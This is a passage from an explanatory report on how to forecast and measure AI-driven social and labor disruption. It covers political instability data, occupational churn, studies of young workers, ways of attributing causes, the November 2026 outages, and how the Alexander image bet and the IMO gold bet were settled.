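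### Preparing without a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that probabilities of catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can base a probability on thousands of past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an eclipse from a tested theory. Someone who gives AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe has no comparable record or theory, so the number is mostly a hunch, even though it looks like a measurement.

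Waiting for outcomes would hardly help show which forecast is better. If one forecaster gives upheaval a 5% chance in each decade and another gives it 20%, the probability of five quiet decades is 0.95⁵, or 77%, under the first forecast and 0.8⁵, or 33%, under the second. A reader who began by trusting the two equally should, after those fifty years, be only about 70% confident in the first, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of four.

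The argument is strongest for human extinction, which has no precedents. It is weaker for mass unemployment, which has happened several times. AI caused none of those episodes, but a forecaster can still study how often they occurred and how long they lasted.

Scenario planners avoid the dispute about numbers by asking what a government would need to do in each of several futures. Sarma and colleagues note that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and recommend using AI forecasts in the same way, to identify futures that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. A labor ministry could describe one future in which office hiring collapses within two years and another in which it declines over twenty, then check whether its benefits system could handle the first. If a forecaster put the chance of that collapse at 20%, the ministry still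 wouldn't know whether retraining would lower the risk.

The RAND team still wants forecasts, but ones that show how outcomes depend on decisions. It also wants triggers that make planners reconsider their assumptions. One suggested trigger is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Whether that will happen is itself a forecasting question, and a clairvoyant would have to ask what "substantially" means before answering it. If planners don't define the trigger, they could end up arguing about whether it has happened just when they need to act.

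### Measuring resilience instead

Researchers can study a society's ability to withstand disruption without waiting for the disruption to happen. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) divides this ability into three parts. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond just after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as training more security specialists. The paper's examples concern cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, but researchers could extend the approach to job losses by measuring household savings, the speed of benefit payments and the supply of retraining places.

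A trial on Australia produced practical suggestions, including larger medical stockpiles and screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but no overall score. Without an ideal level of resilience or comparable scores for other countries, Gandhi and colleagues couldn't tell whether Australia's preparations were adequate. Like people who write forecasting questions, they also had to deal with imperfect proxies. For example, one possible indicator of a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals is its number of GitHub users, but programmers of all kinds use that website to share code.

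In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to companies that release AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They chose 16 indicators, such as whether a company can quickly halt an agent and whether it publicly reports incidents, and searched 21 Microsoft documents for evidence of each. The evidence was strongest for safety measures that also served the company's products, such as tests of what agents can do and controls on what they may access. It was weaker for fixed limits, public incident reports and remedies for people harmed by an agent.

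Simons and colleagues think resilience suits problems that nobody can fully specify in advance. A fund that quickly replaces lost wages would help whether the jobs disappeared because of AI, a pandemic or a banking crash, so the government wouldn't need to predict the cause. This is probably the best argument for measuring resilience, especially for people who expect AI to bring "weirdness" but can't say what kind.

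But the same paper also describes resilience as specific to a particular threat, and a wage fund would do little against a cyberattack. Its assessment of Microsoft covers only what the company has published, so Microsoft may have safeguards that the assessment missed, and those it has published may not work. Nobody has yet tested whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents, so treating a high score as evidence of resilience still relies on an unresolved forecast.

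### Forecasts that change the outcome

If people act on a forecast, even a clear question with a reliable source can fail to test it. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, called reflexivity, among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

Suppose mass graduate unemployment has a 60% chance of happening if the government does nothing. The government will start a hiring program if a respected panel publishes a probability above 30%, and the program will cut the chance to 10%. The panel then cannot publish an accurate probability. If it publishes a number above 30%, the program starts and the true chance falls to 10%. If it publishes 30% or less, there is no program and the true chance stays at 60%.

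The scores would also reward the wrong forecaster. If the panel says 60% and the program works, the panel's Brier score is 0.36, while a sceptic who said 10% all along gets a better score of 0.01, even though the graduates have jobs because of the panel's warning. Karger and colleagues write in their paper on existential risk that "it would be poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck".

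A forecast can also hasten what it predicts. Employers who believe that AI will soon do all junior work may stop hiring and training juniors now. If a published probability above 50% frightened enough employers to raise the true chance of the predicted outcome to 90%, while a lower one left it at 10%, a panel that published either 90% or 10% would be accurate. The outcome couldn't show which panel understood AI better, because each forecast would have influenced the probability it was meant to estimate.

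Organizers can reduce the problem by keeping forecasts sealed until the date has passed, but then nobody can use the warning. They can instead ask for the chance of unemployment if the government starts no program. That forecast remains useful, but if the government responds to the warning by starting a program, the organizers annul the question because its condition wasn't met.

### The forecasters' reply

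Planners who refuse to state a probability still have to decide how much to spend. Suppose a $2 billion program would certainly prevent a $40 billion loss if upheaval came, and would be useless otherwise. The program is worth its cost only if the chance of upheaval is above 5%. Officials who fund it because they think it is worth the money are treating the chance as above 5%, whether or not they say so. Scenario planners make a similar judgment when they decide which futures are plausible enough to study. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which risks to include in their framework requires evidence about how likely and how severe they are.

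This reply doesn't show that anybody needs a precise number. The officials only need to know whether the probability is above or below 5%, so a dispute between 15% and 40% wouldn't affect their decision. A dispute between 2% and 15% would, and refusing to discuss probabilities would only hide it.

Forecasters also object that without outcomes, nobody learns who judges well. In the existential-risk paper, Karger and colleagues accept this limit on their method. They call scores based on other people's forecasts a silver standard and scores based on outcomes a gold standard. They would trust the silver standard only where it reduces random variation or bias in forecasts, or predicts things that people can later check.

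They suggest that organizers who ask a question that will take years to resolve also ask forecasters to predict the other team's answer, and score that prediction at once. The same people should also forecast events over the next few years, so that their accuracy can be checked against what happens. If someone predicted colleagues' views of 2046 almost perfectly but kept missing next year's employment figures, that would suggest skill at predicting colleagues rather than the economy.

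Karger and colleagues expect the most useful forecasters to be people who update their beliefs well over short periods, and they think planning one to five years ahead could be valuable even if longer forecasts prove little better than chance. This is a reasonable case for scoring short-term forecasts. It helps less in judging whether Gates is right about the next twenty years, because a good record on yearly questions may not carry over to twenty-year forecasts.

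## Whether social disruption can be measured and traced to AI

Resolving a forecast of AI upheaval requires a measure of upheaval and a way to tell whether AI caused it. Supporters of exact questions and supporters of judges disagree about how far existing statistics can provide either. Both can draw on decades of research measuring political instability, changes in work and public worry, most of it done for reasons unrelated to AI.

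### Political instability

The Political Instability Task Force, which has kept a list of state failures since 1994, has one of the strictest definitions. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) describes four kinds of failure: revolutionary war, ethnic war, adverse regime change, and genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents). A conflict counts as a war only if each side mobilizes at least 1,000 people and the violence kills at least 1,000, with more than 100 deaths in at least one year. An adverse regime change usually means a fall of six points or more within three years on the Polity index, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy.

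Applying these rules still requires judgment. Polity scores are accurate only to within two points, so analysts individually review every case within two points of the threshold, about 15% of the cases they examine. They also have to decide whether a central government has nearly collapsed, and these near-collapses account for about a third of the adverse regime changes.

After merging overlapping events, the researchers counted 171 episodes of instability from 1955 to 2018, or about 2.7 a year. The data cover 167 countries, so roughly one country in 60 had an episode each year, though the share was somewhat higher in the early decades, when there were fewer countries. A forecaster could start from that rate and adjust it for AI.

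The list would be a poor test of Gates's forecast, though, because it leaves out much of what people call turbulence. Most of the mass movements that ended communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989–90 don't count as revolutionary wars, since neither side used much violence. Abrupt moves toward democracy don't count as adverse regime changes either. Someone who predicted in 1985 that the region would soon become turbulent could easily have lost a bet based on this list.

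The public state-failure and Polity data from the Center for Systemic Peace also end in 2018, so they can't settle a question about 2030 unless somebody resumes the work. A question would have to name a version of the data too, because a review in January 2001 substantially changed which events were on the list.

For smaller upheavals, a question writer could use event counts from the organization Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which records individual protests, riots and battles and updates its data weekly. It recorded more than 10,000 demonstrations in the United States in three months of summer 2020, nearly all peaceful. A question about the number of riots in a given year would resolve easily. However, ACLED's American records begin in 2020, so they include no calmer decade for comparison, and ACLED counts a march as one event whether 40 or 40,000 people attend.

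The International Monetary Fund's Reported Social Unrest Index has a longer record, with monthly values for 130 countries going back to 1985. That is long enough to establish a country's normal range. But the index is based on how often newspapers report unrest, so a change in press coverage can move it even if the amount of unrest stays the same. For example, editors who become interested in AI layoffs may send a reporter to a small protest that they would once have ignored.

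Peter Turchin, who studies long-run patterns in history, tries to measure the pressure that builds before unrest. His political stress indicator multiplies three quantities that stand for popular discontent, competition among would-be elites for too few positions, and the financial weakness of the state. In a 2010 letter to the journal *Nature*, he warned of growing instability in the United States and western Europe, with a peak around 2020.

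Mass protests followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol the next January. Whether Turchin was right depends on the measure. A count of demonstrations would support his forecast, but the unrest killed far fewer than 1,000 people, so it wouldn't qualify as a war under the Task Force's rules. He set no threshold in his letter. The cause is also uncertain, because a pandemic had closed schools and workplaces a few weeks before the protests began. A forecast about AI could have the same problem. If AI left many graduates without professional jobs, Turchin's indicator would rise, but it would also rise if universities enrolled more students.

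### The mix of jobs

Labor economists can measure how much a country's work has changed with the occupational dissimilarity index:

*D* = ½ Σ |share now − share then|

Each share is an occupation's percentage of all jobs, and the vertical bars mean that losses and gains both count as positive. Here is an invented economy with three occupations.

| Occupation | Share then | Share now | Size of change |
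|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 50% | 44% | 6 |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 |
| Electricians | 20% | 23% | 3 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 12 |

*D* is half of 12, or 6%, so at least six in every hundred workers would have had to change occupation to turn the old mix into the new one. Halving is necessary because a clerk who becomes a nurse is counted twice, as a loss and as a gain. Growth in nursing can't offset the loss of clerks in *D*, although it could in LEAP's employment baskets.

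*D* misses other kinds of disruption. It would be zero if AI eliminated a fifth of the jobs in every occupation, because the shares would stay the same. It would also be zero if every clerk kept the same job title but spent the day correcting a machine's work. Sampling errors, however, inflate *D*, because an error in either direction adds to it. If two separate surveys of 50,000 workers each covered 20 equally common occupations, and nothing had changed between them, *D* would still average about 1.1%.

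*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) provides a normal range by following 20 broad groups of occupations back to 1880. Its measure, churn, adds up the changes without halving them, so it is twice *D*. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which added 1.7 points to churn. The most volatile period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share fell by more than 13 points and transportation's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railroads. The least volatile was 1990 to 2017. *False Alarmism* (2017), from ITIF, a think tank that wants faster technological innovation, also found churn at a historic low, using data from 1850 to 2015.

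The choice of end date can reverse a conclusion about whether a period was unusually disruptive. From 2010 to 2019, churn was lower than in almost every decade since the 1880s. When Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the difference comes from the three extra years and part from the pandemic. Two people who bet in 2010 on whether the coming years would be unusually disruptive could each cite the same table as support, unless they had agreed on an end year.

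The Budget Lab at Yale has applied the dissimilarity index to the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which covers the first 33 months, reports that the mix of jobs changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet. But the faster change began before ChatGPT. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the sectors with the biggest shifts, led by information, had been volatile for years.

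Yale's newer results are similar. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 14, 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The measures of AI use are less reliable than the job counts. In the 2025 study, the share of workers in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks was either about 70% or only a few percent, depending on how the researchers treated tasks with no data.

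*D* could settle a question well because the government surveys behind it come out monthly, and anyone can calculate it once the question specifies the occupations and the two dates. The Yale researchers are confident that their approach would detect a large disruption, but they concede that it could miss a small one. It could therefore miss the damage that some people expect AI to do to young graduates' prospects.

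### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of disruption from AI in the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could help with or do. After adjusting for shocks that hit whole companies, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

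*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% in July 2025. The earlier 16% comes from a different calculation, so it isn't comparable with these figures. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the least exposed. The 19% is the shortfall of the first group relative to the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), so about half of it reflects growth in the comparison group. Companies seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

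The Stanford researchers describe these as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. There is some evidence that AI contributed, since the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and remains when the researchers exclude technology companies. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before people were using generative AI widely. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

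Other studies published that autumn had mixed results. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because workers in those occupations take longer to find new jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares college majors and reports that employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

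These results can all be true, since the researchers compared different groups. Kaymak ranked occupations by what AI can do, while Peter McCrory of Anthropic, who found no such difference in unemployment in July, ranked them by what people actually automate with Claude. Unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, which says AI may be partly responsible. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims about harm to particular groups premature.

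A forecasting question can be resolved even if economists still disagree. The Stanford lab now updates its main results monthly, so someone could ask whether the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 will be at least 25% in June 2028. The question would have to specify the age group, the measure of exposure and the calculation, because the lab has already revised its methods once. It would then have a clear answer, though a yes would not prove that AI caused the gap.

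### Public worry

Pollsters can also ask people about the upheaval they experience. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In December 2025, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, a category that includes AI. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was 2%, and she gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed 7%. Her forecast runs to December 31, so it was still open on December 5.

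Cotra calls the measure awkward and would prefer to use how people typically rank AI among all issues, but she knows of no regular poll that asks this. Under Gallup's wording, someone who always ranks AI second is never counted, and someone who has lost a job to AI may well answer "unemployment" or "the economy". The numbers are also tiny. In a poll of 1,000 people, a rise from 1% to 2% means ten more respondents, which could easily happen by chance.

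The results of polls on whether people like AI could change more. Cotra cites one by David Shor in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 percentage points, with 24% unsure. She expected optimists to lead by about 4 points at the end of 2026, and gave a one-in-five chance that pessimists would lead by more than 10. Her forecast can be resolved only if someone runs a similar poll around that date.

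Public worry has been a bad guide to changes in work. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the mass job losses it expected. Those losses never came, as Deming and colleagues point out, and a larger share of Americans has a job now than did then. Fear of automation was widespread again in the 2010s, when a much-cited study estimated that computers could soon replace nearly half of American jobs, yet churn before the pandemic was close to its historical low. Polls are direct evidence for a forecast that people will feel they are living through an upheaval, but a forecast of job losses has to be checked against a count of jobs.

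### Three ways to establish a cause

The writer of a question about AI's influence has to specify how the resolver will recognize that influence, and there are three main ways to do this.

The quickest way to trace disruption to AI is to wait for an official body to name AI as the cause. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. A question about the number of yes answers would take minutes to resolve. But the answers come from employers, and some have reason to overstate AI's role to impress investors, while others have reason to understate it to avoid angering their remaining staff. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss, in a dashboard developed with California's employment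 department. Forecasters who used it would have to accept its definition of "AI-related".

Both sources have a larger gap, because AI's effect on young workers, if there is one, seems to come through hiring. A company that decides not to recruit next year's graduates files no layoff notice, and the graduates usually can't claim unemployment insurance because they have no work history. The employer may also never write down why it didn't hire someone. Marshall and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in their work on genocide, where a state's intent to target civilians is hard to establish without documents that record the policy.

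The second design compares people or places more exposed to AI with those less exposed. The estimated effect is the change in the more exposed group minus the change in the less exposed group, which removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a general recession. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Kaymak, and Fairlie and Wu all make this kind of comparison.

This design can exaggerate the harm if people move between the groups. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. The counts become 90 and 110, so employment in the exposed group is 18% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other group, even though nobody is out of work. The actual changes in the ADP records are similar, a fall of 11% and a rise of 10%, though the real groups differ in size. The design can also miss harm entirely, because the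 gap would be zero if AI reduced hiring equally in every occupation.

The third design compares actual outcomes with a forecast that left AI out. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. If that trend had continued, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are 31.9 million. The two organizations suspect that AI contributed to the gap, and say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have too.

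This is the only one of the three that estimates the total effect on a whole economy, but it attributes everything the forecast left out to AI. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed path. The shortfall of 1.5 million would disappear if, even without AI, white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than assumed. And because the researchers chose their trend line after seeing the outcome, a sceptic can question whether a different starting year would have given the same result. Two forecasters could avoid that argument by agreeing now on a baseline and a margin for its usual errors, and counting only departures beyond that margin as disruption.

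### The outages of November 2026

A week of technology failures is a hard test for these designs, because AI seems to have contributed to at least one of them without directly breaking anything. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the incidents.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Explanation |
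|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Air traffic, for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departing flights | A system outage |
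| November 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Website and app sign-ins | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance |

The government and the companies found no evidence that the incidents were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft specifically ruled out AI. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. The NSA outage is harder to separate from AI. A month earlier, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and organizations rushed to install repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

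Under the first design, the answer depends on which official's statement counts and how directly AI has to be involved. The NSA called the work routine maintenance, while Clayton blamed patching. Neither said AI took the network down. To answer yes, a resolver would have to combine Clayton's explanation with the separate fact that AI helped find the flaws.

Lawyers often test such chains by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the supposed cause. Without AI, the NSA probably wouldn't have been repairing those flaws that month. But it wouldn't have lost its network if the repaired systems had restarted properly, so by the same test the repair was also a cause. A human researcher might have found the flaws a year later and set off a similar rush. Or a hostile government might have found them first, in which case AI may have prevented something worse than an outage. A forecast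 of disruption from AI therefore needs a rule for whether the harm AI prevents offsets the harm it causes.

The second design would compare computer systems that needed the PHP repair with systems that did not. If 30 of every 1,000 repaired systems failed within a month, compared with 10 of every 1,000 others, the repair would account for about 20 of the 30 failures. This would be good evidence that the rush caused outages in general, but it couldn't show whether the NSA's outage was one of the 20. Organizations would also have to share records of their failures, which intelligence agencies seldom do.

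The third design would test whether seven prominent outages in seven days is more than usual. If outages were independent and normally averaged two a week, a given week would have about a 0.5% chance of seven or more. A cluster like this would not prove that something had changed, because the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%, and people only began counting after the cluster had caught their attention. The count may also depend on news coverage, since a problem with Marriott's sign-ins might not have made the national news in a quieter month.

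A judge couldn't settle the matter from press coverage either. Mathis (2026) put AI in the headline, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, the day after the last outages and described a spree of panic buying. Two days later, Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, argued more narrowly that AI agents will keep finding flaws and companies will keep racing to repair them. The panic buying was a social disturbance whatever caused the outages, and people who blamed AI could have joined in even if AI played no part.

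A question writer could put the chain of causes into the resolution criteria. For example, will a US government agency state before 2028 that fixing a flaw found with AI's help took one of its systems offline for at least four hours? This question would count the indirect route Barmann describes and exclude Microsoft's outage. The answer would still depend on what agencies choose to disclose. Clayton's remarks alone wouldn't be enough to resolve the question as yes, because somebody would also have to establish how long the NSA's network was down.

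## How disputes over technology predictions were settled

Even careful criteria can fail when an event happens in a way the question writer didn't imagine. Forecasters have seen this more often with AI's abilities than with its effects on society, because many predictions about what AI would be able to do have already reached their deadlines. Those predictions were also easier to judge, since anybody can look at a picture and a mathematician can check a proof.

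### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected ordinary progress to fix the problem within months. A reader called Vitor thought a real solution would need something close to human-level intelligence.

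Alexander and his opponent bet $100, on terms that Alexander reprints in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to whichever image generator Alexander judged best, and it would make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

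Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted a robot with a little hat as a farmer, reasoning that a robot farmer was a harder request than a farmer. Another Google model, PARTI, passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh picture, but the terms allowed only ten.

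Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI asked ten of his workers to grade Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on the llama with a bell on its tail, because some saw a globe instead of a bell and others thought the robot was holding it. None recognized a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and apologized.

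| Picture | Alexander on Imagen, 2022 | Surge on Imagen, 2022 | Surge on DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Alexander on GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a library, raven with a key in its mouth (stained glass) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Man in a factory, cat in a top hat (oil painting) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Child on a llama with a bell on its tail (digital art) | Pass | Split | Fail | Pass |
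| Astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick (3D render) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball (pixel art) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Clear passes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In its second round of grading, Surge AI found a good way to handle close calls. It showed two of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures that had nearly passed to people who didn't know the prompt and asked them to describe what they saw. In one picture, the astronaut turned out not to be holding the fox, which wore red lipstick and floated alongside. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but one viewer took the supposed lipstick for a cherry. A grader who knows the prompt is looking for lipstick and may see it when it isn't there.

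Meanwhile, other people had started forecasting the verdict. Metaculus' question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on "Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The 85 forecasters' final collective estimate was 90%, but Metaculus resolved the question as no, which gives the group a poor Brier score of 0.81. To do well, they had to predict both how good the pictures would be and how strict Chen would be. Some traders on a similar prediction market responded by insulting Chen.

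By the end of 2024 the bet had no grader, because Chen had stopped answering Alexander's messages. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader gave Google's newer Imagen 3 four passes out of five. Alexander counted three passes in Imagen 3 pictures from December. Either score would have won the bet, but after his earlier embarrassment Alexander waited for the agreed date.

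On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o passed all five prompts on the first attempt, and Gwern ruled for Alexander. The ruling still required a judgment about the basketball, which Gwern was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that Vitor conceded the bet but complained that Alexander had changed people to robots, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized.

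The ruling settled the $100 bet, but Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, still disagreed about what the pictures proved. Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He also pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. Alexander replied that GPT-4o handled new prompts of about the same difficulty, and that he had already reported its failure on a longer one. In 2022, in *Open Thread 242*, he had stood by a weaker claim, that he had "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough.

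This bet survived a premature claim, an improvised change of terms and a missing grader mainly because anyone could repeat the test. When Imagen's pictures were inconclusive, the two sides could wait for a better model and run the same prompts again.

### A gold medal under five sets of terms

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high school students. They get six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and the best scores earn gold medals. In 2021 two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared their estimates of the probability that an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano settled on 8% and Yudkowsky on at least 16%.

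Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, since log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1. If none did, Christiano should gain about an eighth of a bit, since log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13. A reader who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, but Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano later softened the proposal because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

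Yudkowsky and Christiano described different events in their bet. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest it entered. The difference matters because a company that builds its AI after the contest can train it on the published solutions. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, one trader proposed a third reading, in which a new model's result on the 2024 exam could decide the bet if the model had never seen the problems. Another thought this plainly broke the rule that the AI must be built before the contest. Christiano eventually ruled that only the 2025 contest would count.

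Shortly before that contest, Christiano posted much longer terms on Manifold. The AI would have the same 4.5 hours a day as the students. It could generate many proofs for a problem but had to choose one to submit, and only fully correct solutions would count. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. If a company didn't disclose how long its system had run, and the system seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, Christiano would assume that it had exceeded the time limit. He thought several of these situations were unlikely to arise. He would have given about 10% instead of 8% to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 paper until December, and he admitted that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on that basis.

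In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The threshold for gold was 35, so losing one point in grading would have meant silver. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while three former medalists, who all had to agree, graded OpenAI's.

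The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other or with the students' scores unless an outsider controlled the conditions. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions, submits only the best answer from six students, or quietly withdraws the team if nobody solves anything. Christiano's terms already covered most of these tricks. Quiet withdrawals didn't matter to his bet, because one company's success was enough to settle it.

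On LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had posted the forecasts, one commenter thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it satisfied the "technical capability" wording.

| Question | Condition that mattered | Effect of the July results |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's market on Manifold | Either man acknowledges that an AI built before the contest won gold | The price rose from 45% to 93% |
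| A narrower Manifold market | The public could use the AI before the contest | Resolved as no |
| Polymarket | One of two named AI prizes confirms the win | "No" went on to trade at 99.9 cents |
| Metaculus | The AI is open source | Closed models couldn't count |
| A $500 bet on LessWrong | The Metaculus terms, without the open-source rule | Closed models could count |

Polymarket, where people trade with real money, named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize as the sources for settling its market. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which tracks the trades, 929 traders traded about $1 million. Neither company had won gold through those two competitions, so a trader who correctly predicted the July results but hadn't read the line about sources could end up with a "Yes" contract worth a tenth of a cent. Polymarket used the same two sources for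 2026, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows traders paying 82 cents for "Yes". They apparently expected either one of the prizes to confirm a win this time or a more generous ruling.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required the AI to be open source, as its title states. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* copied the terms but removed that requirement, and both sides named an adjudicator in case they disagreed. Some readers still wanted to exclude any AI trained on old olympiad problems, but the bettor replied that every human contestant practices on them too.

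The narrower Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, led to an argument over which prompting strategies should count. None of the publicly available models came close to gold in an independent evaluation, but a research group then reported solving five problems by putting one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, through an elaborate series of prompts. The market's creator insisted that a strategy counted only if people could have designed it without knowing the solutions. The creator also said that if exactly the same strategy earned gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems with the same models, everyone who had bet on "Yes" would get twice what they would have won.

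The outcome depended as much on that year's problems as on the wording. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem instead of the usual two, and that it was exceptionally hard. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated no harder than medium. With a second hard problem, both companies might have missed gold, and Christiano would have looked like the better forecaster even though the AI was the same.

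### Two definitions of general AI

Metaculus has tried to define general AI with lists of tests in two questions, one about the first "weakly general" system and the other about the first general one. Each question requires a single system to pass all four tests on its list. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes both lists.

| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
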